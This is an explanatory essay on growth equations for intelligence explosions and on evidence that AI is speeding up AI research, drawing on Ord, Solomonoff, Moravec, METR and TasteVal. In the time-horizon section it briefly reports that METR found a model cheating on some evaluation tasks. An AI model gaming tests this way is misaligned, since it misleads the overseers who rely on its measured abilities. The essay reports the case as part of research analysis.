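The constant k sets the pace, and the exponent r describes how much the present level of A helps further progress. Each doubling of A adds twice as much as the previous one, but A rises 2^r times as fast, so the doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time, and growth is exponential. If r is 1/2, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last, and A falls further and further behind an exponential. If r is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and the curve is a hyperbola.

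Any exponent above 1 makes A reach infinity in a finite time. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, calculated how long this takes for a curve that starts at level 1 with k equal to 1. It takes one unit of time with an exponent of 2, ten units with 1.1, and a hundred with 1.01. He had been surprised that an exponent as low as 2 produced a singularity.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives a rule for any equation of the form dA/dt = f(A). As Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains, climbing a small step dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up all the steps from the starting level A0 to infinity gives the date of the asymptote:

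t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A0 to infinity

If this integral is finite and f(A) is positive at every level A passes through, A reaches infinity at time t*. If the integral is infinite, A stays finite at all times.

### Faster than exponential, but always finite

The equation dA/dt = A log A falls between exponential growth and growth with an asymptote. Its percentage growth rate is log A, which keeps rising, so the growth is super-exponential. The integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which increases very slowly but without limit, so A does not reach infinity in finite time. The logarithm of A grows exponentially, which makes the growth of A double exponential. The number of zeros in A doubles at regular intervals, so A goes from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million.

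The table shows how long A takes to multiply under several equations, starting from level 1 with k equal to 1. It uses A(1 + log A), as Moravec did, because log A is zero at level 1 and growth would never start without the added 1.

| dA/dt | Tenfold | Thousandfold | Millionfold | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √A | 4.3 | 61 | 1,998 | never |
| A | 2.3 | 6.9 | 13.8 | never |
| A^1.01 | 2.3 | 6.7 | 12.9 | 100 |
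| A(1 + log A) | 1.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | never |
| A² | 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.999999 | 1 |

Growth at a rate of A^1.01 has an asymptote and growth at a rate of A(1 + log A) does not, yet the second reaches a millionfold gain in about a fifth of the time. It is faster at every level up to about 10^281, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For the next few decades, how steep a curve is at the levels machines might actually reach therefore matters more than whether it has an asymptote.

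The zone between exponential and singular growth is narrow. Moravec found that squaring the factor (1 + log A) brings the singularity back, at time 1. Kurzweil nevertheless thought technology was in this zone. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he gave two derivations. In one, knowledge speeds up computers, computers speed up the growth of knowledge, and the resources society devotes to computing grow exponentially. In the other, he argued that the value of a network to each user grows with the logarithm of the number of users, so its total value grows as n log n, and added a term of that form to the growth of knowledge. Both give a double exponential, which he thought matched the historical data.

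Sandberg found a weak point in Kurzweil's derivation from resources, which assumes that spending on computing grows at a fixed exponential rate regardless of how knowledge grows. If faster progress also attracted more spending, as one would expect, the equation would have a finite-time singularity after all.

Kurzweil rejected power laws with an exponent above 1 mainly because he could not imagine infinite knowledge in a world of apparently finite matter and energy. But his own curve, A(1 + log A), has almost the same problem. In the units of the table, it takes 2.7 units of time to reach a million and only 5.2 to reach 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. A finite world would stop either curve, so we can expect every such equation to fail eventually, and the limit is a poor reason to choose between them.

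### Solomonoff and Moravec

The best-known argument for an asymptote concerns computer speed. Suppose human engineers double the speed of computers every two years, and AIs that run on those computers then take over the engineering. When speed doubles, the AIs think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and the one after that three months. The series 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... adds up to 4, so speed becomes infinite after four years.

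Writers usually credit this argument to Solomonoff, although his own model was about money. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, let C be the size of the computer-science community, counting both people and AIs, with the original human community as 1. Spending at a rate R buys AI scientists, and the computing power that each dollar buys grows at a rate proportional to C. With C equal to 1, this computing power doubles every four years, which fixes a constant a at log(2)/4, or about 0.173. Combining the two relationships gives

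dC/dt = a(C² − 1)/2 + R

The C² term makes C reach infinity in a finite time for any positive R. If R is 1, meaning that a year's spending at the original price buys as many AI scientists as there are human ones, C becomes infinite after about 4.5 years. If R is 0.1, it takes 11 years, and if R is 0.01, about 21.4. Solomonoff printed 4.62, 11.11 and 21.51, each slightly higher than the equation gives. Cutting the budget to a hundredth makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the feedback.

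Most of the growth also comes at the end. With R at 0.1, the community takes 5.3 years to double, 9.8 years to reach ten times its original size, and 10.9 years to reach a hundred times. Its growth would look fairly ordinary for years, and then it would grow tenfold in the last thirteen months.

Solomonoff based R = 0.1 on cost estimates. He guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985 and that the price would halve about every four years, falling to about $10,000 by 2025. If Carlsmith's estimate of that power is right, this was a remarkably good forecast, given the price of an H100. Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity, writing that infinities in science usually indicate that the equations are breaking down. He predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold.

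Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, modelled knowledge directly, assuming that each fixed addition to it multiplies computer speed by a fixed factor. If people alone add knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers alone add it, in proportion to their speed, speed reaches infinity. Moravec thought the most realistic case was one where both contribute, with people working at a constant pace until the machines overtake them.

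Under this mixed model, the departure from Moore's law would be unmistakable only shortly before the singularity, so there would be very little warning. Suppose computers double in speed every two years when people work alone. About nine years before the singularity, computers would be only 5% faster than under Moore's law alone. They would be about 55% faster three years before, and about ten times faster three and a half months before.

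Moravec thought his first assumption was too optimistic, because new ideas often make old ones obsolete instead of multiplying their effect, and because searching a larger body of knowledge takes more computing. He tried weaker assumptions and found that the singularity was hard to remove. If the speed of each computer and the number of computers both grow only in proportion to knowledge, total computing power grows with the square of knowledge, which is enough to produce a singularity. Growth became exponential only when total computing power was proportional to knowledge.

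### When ideas get harder to find

Neither Solomonoff nor Moravec allowed for improvements becoming harder to find, the obstacle that Bostrom and Hanson both emphasised. Keeping Moore's law going has taken ever more researchers and money. The economist Charles Jones built this obstacle into a model in 1995, and most recent work on AI starts from his equation:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the stock of ideas, L the number of researchers and δ their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work. When it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress. The exponent β is greater than 0 and describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If L is constant, A grows more slowly than an exponential. Steady exponential growth requires more and more researchers. Population growth has supplied them, so economists call the theory semi-endogenous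 growth.

AI changes the result because improvements in software also create researchers. Let A be the efficiency of AI programs, and suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of computers C. The effective number of researchers is then C × A, and substituting it for L gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

This is a power law with r equal to 1 + λ − β, so it has an asymptote whenever λ is greater than β. When programs become 1% more efficient, the larger AI workforce speeds up research by λ%, while the greater difficulty slows it by β%. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.1 and the growth rate rises without limit. If β is 0.7, r is 0.9 and the growth rate gradually falls. Hanson's self-improving engineer, whose tasks become 2% harder each time it becomes 1% smarter, is an informal version of the second case.

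*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) extends the test to several feedback loops at once. It uses elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. Suppose that making algorithms 1% more efficient raises AI capability by 0.5%, and that raising capability by 1% speeds up algorithmic research by 1.4%. Multiplying these elasticities gives 0.7. Better algorithms also affect later research directly, because some new ideas build on old ones while others become harder to find. If this direct effect is 0.2, the total is 0.9, so progress slows and growth fades out. If it is 0.4, the total is 1.1, and progress accelerates without any more people or computers.

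Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration and reserve "intelligence explosion" for a capability that becomes infinite at a finite date. They also warn that elasticities can change. An acceleration can stop when AIs run short of data or computers for experiments, or reach the parts of research that only people can do.

Jones's equation also treats researchers as interchangeable. The economist Karthik Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), he therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research each unit of computing power yields on those tasks.

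Tadepalli finds that computing power and AI capability must both improve fast enough, and that extra progress in one cannot make up for too little in the other. Under his assumptions about how much the remaining tasks slow the rest, a laboratory whose AIs can do half of all research tasks could raise its output at most about sixfold, even with unlimited computing power. At 90% of tasks, the limit is about 370-fold. Greater capability alone is also limited. If a laboratory with 1,000 people and enough computers to do the work of 9,000 more automated every task, it would have the output of at most 10,000 researchers until its AIs became more efficient.

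In the version of the Singularity that depends on cheap computing power, a hardware overhang supplies an enormous workforce on the first day, but that workforce can do only the tasks its program can do.

### The time it takes to go round once

All these equations treat improvement as continuous, but a laboratory has to design, train and test a new AI before that AI can help build the next one, just as engineers have to manufacture a chip before anyone can use it. Nuclear physics shows why this delay matters. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes the first self-sustaining artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each generation of neutrons was 1.0006 times as large as the one before, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. Fermi shut the reaction down after twenty-eight minutes.

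He had time to do so because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, from the decay of fission products, which made the average generation much longer. If all the neutrons had emerged at once, the same multiplication factor of 1.0006 would have doubled the level every tenth of a second, too fast for anyone to react.

Ord borrows the term "generation time" from chain reactions, population biology and the study of epidemics for the time a feedback loop takes to complete one cycle. He then replaces the smooth curve with a staircase, in which A rises by some amount at the end of each cycle. Suppose A starts at 1 and each cycle adds A² to it. The smooth equation with the same right-hand side reaches infinity after one unit of time. If each cycle takes a year, the staircase rises through 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 to about 3.3 million after five years, and it is finite at every later date. The staircase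 stays finite under any rule for the size of the steps, because only finitely many cycles fit into a finite period and each adds a finite amount.

An asymptote therefore requires infinitely many cycles in a finite time, so the cycles must keep getting shorter. By Ord's theorem, A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and A eventually passes every level as the cycles continue.

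If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many cycles finish before any given date, so A is still finite then. If A is bounded, it stays finite even after infinitely many cycles. But if the generation times have a finite total and A grows without bound, infinitely many cycles finish by a finite date, and A has passed every finite level by then.

Ord illustrates how sharp the border is with two examples. Suppose the cycles take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. A million cycles take about 14 years and a billion about 21, but the total has no limit, so there is no asymptote even if every cycle multiplies A by 2^A. Now suppose the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly less. All the cycles together take about 101 years, so there is an asymptote even if the nth cycle adds only 1/n to A.

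Generation time also differs from doubling time, which people often use to describe AI progress. Suppose a laboratory releases one new AI each year, and successive releases multiply some ability by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The doubling times are then 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. They keep halving, as in the argument about computer speed, but the generation time is always a year, so there is no asymptote. In the argument about computer speed, each doubling is a complete cycle, so the generation time also shrinks towards zero.

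### A floor under the generation time

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to come arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, and improving the way developers train a model takes months. An AI can rewrite the software scaffold around itself in seconds, but he expects the gains from that alone to run out quickly.

Suppose computer speed doubles after 24 months, then after another 12, 6, 3 and 1.5. Speed has risen 32-fold in 46.5 months, and if the doubling time kept halving, speed would reach infinity at 48 months. If no later doubling could take less than a month, speed would never become infinite, and growth would become exponential, with speed doubling every month. Ten more months would multiply speed by 1,024, for a total gain of nearly 33,000-fold in under five years. If the minimum were six months instead,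 speed would rise eightfold in the first three and a half years, and the next thousandfold gain would take another five.

A minimum length for each improvement cycle rules out an infinite Singularity but does not guarantee a slow takeoff. That minimum determines whether governments have years or weeks to respond.

Ord expects that an explosion might pass through several phases, assuming each cycle multiplies A by a constant factor:

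- Phase 0: people do all the research, and A grows exponentially.
- Phase 1: AIs take over more of the research, the generation time shrinks, and growth is super-exponential.
- Phase 2: AIs do all the research, the generation time reaches its floor, and growth is exponential again but much faster.
- Phase 3: A approaches a ceiling, passes an inflection point and levels off.

Growth in phase 2 depends on how much each cycle adds. If cycles can't get shorter than some minimum time and each adds only a fixed amount, growth becomes linear. Ord also argues that the ceiling could be well below the highest intelligence that physics allows. AIs might reach the best possible design for a neural network on silicon chips, or run out of data about skills that nobody has written down. People who predict an all-knowing machine at the end of an explosion overlook this possibility.

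People who define the Singularity as an intelligence explosion would date it to phase 1, when the growth rate starts to climb, while those who define it as the inflection point, when progress is fastest, would date it to phase 3. If phase 2 lasted ten years, their dates would be at least ten years apart even if they agreed about every event.

### Measures that reach infinity too easily

A curve can also reach infinity when the underlying improvement is finite. Engineers often measure a machine by its mean time between failures. A system that fails at one task in ten completes about ten tasks per failure, and one that fails at one in a thousand completes about a thousand. If the second system stops failing, the measure becomes infinite, although the success rate has only risen from 99.9% to 100%.

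Ord warns that a widely used measure of AI has the same weakness. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. An infinite horizon would mean the model never failed at tasks of the kind METR tests. Such a model might still be poor at learning from a few examples or at original work, and another AI might do much harder tasks with much less computing power. The existing tests cannot show an infinite horizon, because their longest tasks take a person 16 hours.

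Changing to a logarithmic scale does not create or remove an asymptote, since the logarithm of an infinite quantity is also infinite. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithmic, so a steady rise in a player's rating means an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. One observer could call this progress linear and another could call it exponential, but they would agree on whether it had an asymptote.

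*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) distinguishes a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a strong one, in which machine intelligence approaches infinity at a finite date. Kendiukhov preferred the strong definition. He argued that a strong singularity guarantees every other kind, because an infinite quantity has passed any threshold. This holds only if the quantity measures general intelligence. His own calculations used processor speed, which could grow without limit even if nobody knew how to make a computer intelligent.

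### Faster minds and smarter minds

*Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, centers on the distinction between a speed explosion, which is a rapid increase in computing resources, and an intelligence explosion, which is a rapid rise in intelligence far beyond the human level. Hutter asked what would happen if people copied human minds into a simulated world and the computers running it kept getting faster.

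If the computers speed up the minds and their simulated surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice nothing unless they look outside, where everything seems to slow down. An outside observer sees them live through centuries in an afternoon, making the same decisions they would have made at normal speed. If the computers speed up only the minds, the inhabitants have more time to think about each thing they observe but learn less in each hour of their own time. Hutter expected their decisions to improve, perhaps up to a limit set by the scarcity of information. If the extra computing power is used to add inhabitants, none of them becomes smarter, but the society might invent things faster.

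People outside the simulated world would struggle to tell the difference. At first they could record events and replay them in slow motion, but later they would fall too far behind. Hutter thought the simulated world might then look like noise to them, because perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from randomness.

He also asked whether intelligence has a maximum. In noughts and crosses, perfect play is easy to learn, and no amount of intelligence can improve on it. Chess has a best strategy too, though no one has enough computing power to calculate it. Suppose a chess program's skill rose steadily from 0 to 1 over a year, where 1 is perfect play. Its ability, if measured as 1/(1 − skill), would become infinite at the end of the year, although the program would only have reached perfect play.

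Hutter's preferred measure of general intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, also has a maximum score, which only an ideal agent that no real computer could run would reach. He thought people were probably far below this maximum, which would leave room for something that looks like an explosion, but he could not rule out that they were already near it.

Under his distinction, the infinity in the argument about computer speed is a speed explosion. So is the infinity in the semi-endogenous model when A stands for the efficiency of AI programs, an infinity Ord calls a "labour explosion". A speed explosion could still overturn the economy and put enormous power in a few hands. But we cannot tell from an equation for the number of researchers whether millions of fast researchers can invent a deeper kind of mind, which is the question Vinge asked about the dog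 that thinks for a thousand years.

Hutter went further and thought an intelligence explosion was implausible on a fixed stock of computers, even with better algorithms. Tadepalli and Cunningham and colleagues start from that situation and derive conditions under which software progress could keep accelerating by itself. The rapid fall in the cost of running language models weakens Hutter's case because it shows that software can improve enormously on existing chips. But it is mainly evidence about efficiency, and the growth models also require capability to keep rising.

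### How far to trust the equations

Equations show which assumptions lead to which curve. They can also make an informal objection precise, as when the semi-endogenous model turns Bostrom's doubt about Good's intelligence explosion into the condition that growth fades if β exceeds λ. Ord also shows that super-exponential growth does not imply an approaching asymptote.

Choosing the assumptions is a separate problem, which a precise forecast can conceal. Kendiukhov supposed that AI was a hundredfold short of human level and grew exponentially, doubling every 18 months, so that it would catch up in ten years. If its growth then followed a power law with an exponent of 2, it would reach infinity just over two years later, which puts the strong singularity in about 2032. He pointed out that a tenfold error in the starting gap moves the date by less than five years. But if the growth rate depends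 on the logarithm of the AI's intelligence, as in Kurzweil's equation, that intelligence never becomes infinite. The starting gap was the number Kendiukhov found hardest to measure, but it has little effect on the date, which depends completely on an exponent that he had no data to choose.

Such data would have to come from AI systems that already speed up their own development, and even good measurements might not settle the matter. Whether growth has an asymptote depends on how it behaves at every level of ability up to infinity, and researchers can observe only the levels reached so far. Suppose an AI's ability grew by 10%, 20% and 30% in three successive months. If the pattern continued, its ability would rise about 310-fold in a year but still be finite at every date. The first three months would look much the same if growth were heading for an asymptote or about to level off.

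Measurements near the border between fading and explosive growth are the least informative, because a small error in an elasticity there completely changes the predicted long-run result. Ord still counts an elasticity above 1 as evidence for an explosion, but he would also watch whether it is rising and how far the generation time can fall. He suggests that governments could require AI companies to report how long each training cycle takes.

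## Measurements of AI that does AI research

Training cycles set the pace only while software is what AI improves. Chips and factories have longer cycles. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, who work at the research organisation Forethought, distinguish three feedback loops:

- Software: AI develops better training methods, programs and data for the next AI.
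- Chip technology: AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC, so that existing factories turn out better chips.
- Chip production: AI and robots mine the materials, build the factories and run them, so that there are more chips.

Training a leading AI model takes about three months, though developers can add some improvements to a finished model within a day. A factory can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but it would take about a year to print as many AI chips as already exist. Building a new chip factory takes years. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over the work in the same order, starting with software, then chip design, then chip production. AI companies own all the data they need to automate their research, while chip researchers pass much of their knowledge from master to apprentice and have to test ideas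 in the physical world. Chip production also needs advanced robots, and robotics has been one of the slower parts of AI.

The loops could drive three kinds of intelligence explosion. The table gives rough figures from Davidson and colleagues, who estimated the chances assuming that regulation and war do not interfere. The last column gives figures for effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by software efficiency.

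| Explosion | Slowest step | Chance that progress keeps accelerating | Room before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | Training a model (months) | 50% | 12 orders of magnitude |
| Software and chip technology | Printing new chips (many months) | 75% | 18 orders of magnitude |
| Full stack (all three loops) | Building chip factories (years) | 90% | 23 orders of magnitude |

The software-only explosion is the closest to the cheap-computing version of the Singularity, because both run on chips that already exist. A hardware overhang gives the chips' owners many minds on the first day, and a software explosion gets more and better minds out of the same chips over the following months. Both favour whoever has the most chips and the best programs, which Davidson and colleagues expect to be someone in the United States, possibly a single company.

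A full-stack explosion needs mines, power stations and construction crews in many countries, so they expect it to spread power more widely and to involve China and the Gulf states. If molecular manufacturing let factories copy themselves in a week, the slowest step would no longer take years, and the factories' owner would need far fewer suppliers.

Davidson and colleagues consider a takeoff lasting hours or days very unlikely, mainly because compute is limited and training takes three months. The training part of that argument has become weaker. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, about one every month or two. But a company can train several models at once, so the gap between finishing dates may be much shorter than the generation time. A model finished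 in September can contribute little to one finished in October.

### Choosing the next experiment

Nearly all the direct measurements concern the software loop. A large part of AI research is deciding which experiment to run next, because experiments use scarce chips. Researchers use the term "research taste" for the ability to make this decision, choose good problems and interpret results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the experimental part of research taste on eight open-ended tasks.

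The tasks are secret so that no model can train on them, but a task of the same kind is public. In it, the researcher gets about five billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and has to pick 500 million of them, so that a small language model trained on the selection predicts good text as accurately as possible.

The AI under test only described experiments. A second AI, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it and reported the results, so the tested AI's programming skill had little effect on its score. Each attempt could use one H100 chip for 40 hours, spread over at most five days. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts had the same computing time and the same coding assistant, but could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted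 each task, and the AI was compared with the better attempt.

The score is the computing an expert needed to reach a result divided by the computing the model needed to reach the same result. If the expert took 40 chip-hours and the model took 20, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, most of it salary. The leading models' scores doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and have doubled about every three months since.

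Improvement in the quality of the final results has not accelerated. Relative to the expert's final result, and ignoring how much computing the model used, quality has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023. But the models are reaching good answers much faster, so in Hutter's terms the recent progress looks more like a gain in speed than in intelligence.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. They had an AI with web access compare 540 of the models' submissions with the published literature, and it found no truly new component in any of them, or in about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful attempts. The human experts invented nothing either. About 72% of their submissions combined published methods, 20% followed an existing recipe, and 8% substantially changed a published method. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for invention, in which case the test cannot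 show whether people are better than the models at inventing.

The strongest experts measured how much results varied from run to run and then ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. Models also benefited from knowing exactly how the tasks were scored, whereas real research seldom comes with a scoring method. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the scores of two models roughly halved, although four tasks are too few to rule out chance.

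### Trials and surveys of human researchers

The most direct way to measure how much AI helps people is to have them do some tasks with it and some without. METR did this with experienced open-source programmers between February and June 2025, and found that the AI tools of the time made them about 20% slower. It began a larger trial with newer tools that August, but METR (2026) judged the results unreliable because more and more programmers refused to take part rather than work without AI. Those who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so results from the remaining volunteers understate how much the tools help. This kind of trial becomes harder to do well as the tools improve.

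Surveys avoid that problem but depend on people's guesses about how long their work would otherwise have taken. Cunningham and colleagues list several surveys. Technical workers told METR in early 2026 that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's staff estimated that the model Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. In a May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research had found that people judge such gains poorly.

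Counts of finished work have a different weakness because they don't measure quality. The amount of code each Anthropic engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. AI makes it easy to write long programs, and a longer program is not necessarily better.

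The best evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which researchers spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express reports that, on an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and attributed most of the speedup to AI.

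This is a before-and-after comparison of one company, so METR had to infer the cause by ruling out alternatives. Outsiders cannot check all of that reasoning, because Anthropic removed some of the key findings from the published version. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and might show competitors how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), noted that the public models alone fit a single jump in early 2026 with no lasting change of pace. The acceleration is visible only in the unreleased models, so people outside the company would have had little warning of it.

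Staff using the most capable internal model told METR that they were about twelve times as productive as they would have been without AI, while the company as a whole was estimated to be moving 1.9 times as fast. The staff may have exaggerated, and the newest model had been available for only part of the year. But the two numbers could both be right. If people became twelve times as fast at half of their work and no faster at the other half, they would finish all of it about 1.8 times as fast.

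The index has limits too. Epoch AI found signs of acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models by automatically rewarding correct ones. Progress may not have sped up in work that is harder to check. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that AI research could accelerate for a while without much change in the economy.

### Tasks too long to measure

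A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long people need for the task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled people on each task, then fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The AI usually finishes several times faster than a person, so its time horizon is not how long it works on a task.

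GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and seventeen minutes. It always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that took people between ninety minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. After moving to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or grown about sevenfold a year, compared with 165 days, or four- to fivefold a year, on the old set. METR had earlier fitted several curves to data from 2019 to March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date.

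METR has had trouble extending the measurements since then. In May 2026 it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. METR also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. The model's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left out those attempts and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

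Even a reliable time horizon would overstate how much real work AI can do. The tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, and the people METR times are new to the project. Someone who has worked on a program for years often needs far less time to change it. METR also found that models did worse on untidy tasks, and much worse when reviewers judged their work as a whole than when an automatic test scored it.

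### Who picks the problem

The designers of all these tests chose the problems. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the TasteVal tasks and decided what counted as a good result, and METR did the same for the tasks behind its time horizons. A laboratory has to decide for itself which of many vague possibilities should get a month of time on its chips, and it may learn only a year later whether it chose well.

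Anthropic tested part of this ability with TASTE, a set of 92 pairs of AI-written research proposals on AI safety. Experienced researchers chose the proposal they preferred from each pair. Other researchers agreed with these choices about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the choices are a loose standard. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which would have taught them more. A perfect score would therefore show only that a model had learned the researchers' preferences, including any mistaken ones.

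METR found that human researchers at Anthropic remained in control and used AI mostly as an assistant, although it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. McCandlish summarised METR's conclusion as saying that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. Anthropic also reported that its models' research decisions are improving. In a comparison that Cunningham and colleagues describe, Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from about 50% for the company's 2025 models. The comparison covered decisions within projects that people had already started.

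### Can thinking replace experiments?

A laboratory that can run a million AI researchers still has a limited number of chips, which it must divide between the researchers and their experiments. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of the models it released. Most of the rest went into experiments. If researchers need experiments to make progress, adding researchers soon stops helping, which economists call the compute bottleneck.

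Its strength depends on how easily labour can stand in for computing, which economists express as an elasticity of substitution, σ. A common formula for research output is

R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

where L is research labour and E is computing for experiments. If both start at 1 and E stays there, extra labour has the following effect:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with 10,000 times the labour |
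|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 |

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor, is 0.5, adding unlimited AI researchers to a fixed stock of chips can only double output. If σ is 2, a software-only explosion looks plausible even without more chips.

In 2025, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive. A laboratory could settle the question by giving teams random amounts of staff and computing. Since that would be expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the people, twice the computing, or both.

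TasteVal is relevant here because better judgement lets researchers get more from scarce chips. A researcher who needs half as many chip-hours for the same result has, in effect, twice the chips. In the worst row of the table, with labour unlimited, a laboratory whose AIs had 2.3 times the experimental efficiency of its people could raise output 4.6-fold instead of twofold. Output would still have a ceiling, but the ceiling would rise whenever the models' judgement improved. However, TasteVal measures time saved on a single chip, while a big laboratory runs thousands of experiments in parallel.

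Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether more reasoning could replace some experiments. They made Claude Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while an experiment ran, rather than sit idle, until the experiment ended or it had written 200,000 tokens. The model used its chip 1.38 times as efficiently but cost 53% more. The interval for the efficiency ratio, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, so the extra reasoning may have had no effect. In another test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and from earlier results. Researchers do not need to run an experiment whose outcome they can predict. The models had closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best prediction possible given the randomness in the results. On the current trend, they would close 90% of it by late 2030.

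The bottleneck might also lie elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues discuss a 2025 estimate by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that better algorithms improved training efficiency about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold a year for small ones. If many improvements help only at larger scale, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could keep inventing better methods but gain little from them until someone built more data centres. METR reported no significant bottleneck at Anthropic, but the company removed parts of METR's report, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks.

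### How strong the software loop is

Economists summarise the software loop with the return to research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time research input doubles. In the semi-endogenous growth model, this return equals λ/β, and progress by AIs alone accelerates if the return exceeds 1. Davidson and colleagues cite estimates by Epoch AI ranging from 0.8 to 3.5 for different kinds of software. Davidson and Houlden's best estimate is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

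The width of that range matters more than the best guess. Suppose that λ is 0.6, that AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that their software eventually improves a thousandfold. If the return is 0.4, the growth rate by then is about 500 times lower than at the start, and the explosion fades almost at once. If it is 1.2, Davidson and Houlden's best guess, the growth rate has only doubled, so the acceleration would be gentle for a long time. If it is 3.6, the growth rate is about twenty times higher.

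Cunningham and colleagues cite an earlier result by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) among studies which found that software progress does not accelerate merely because better software helps human researchers find the next improvement. Any acceleration has to come from more capable AIs doing more of the research.

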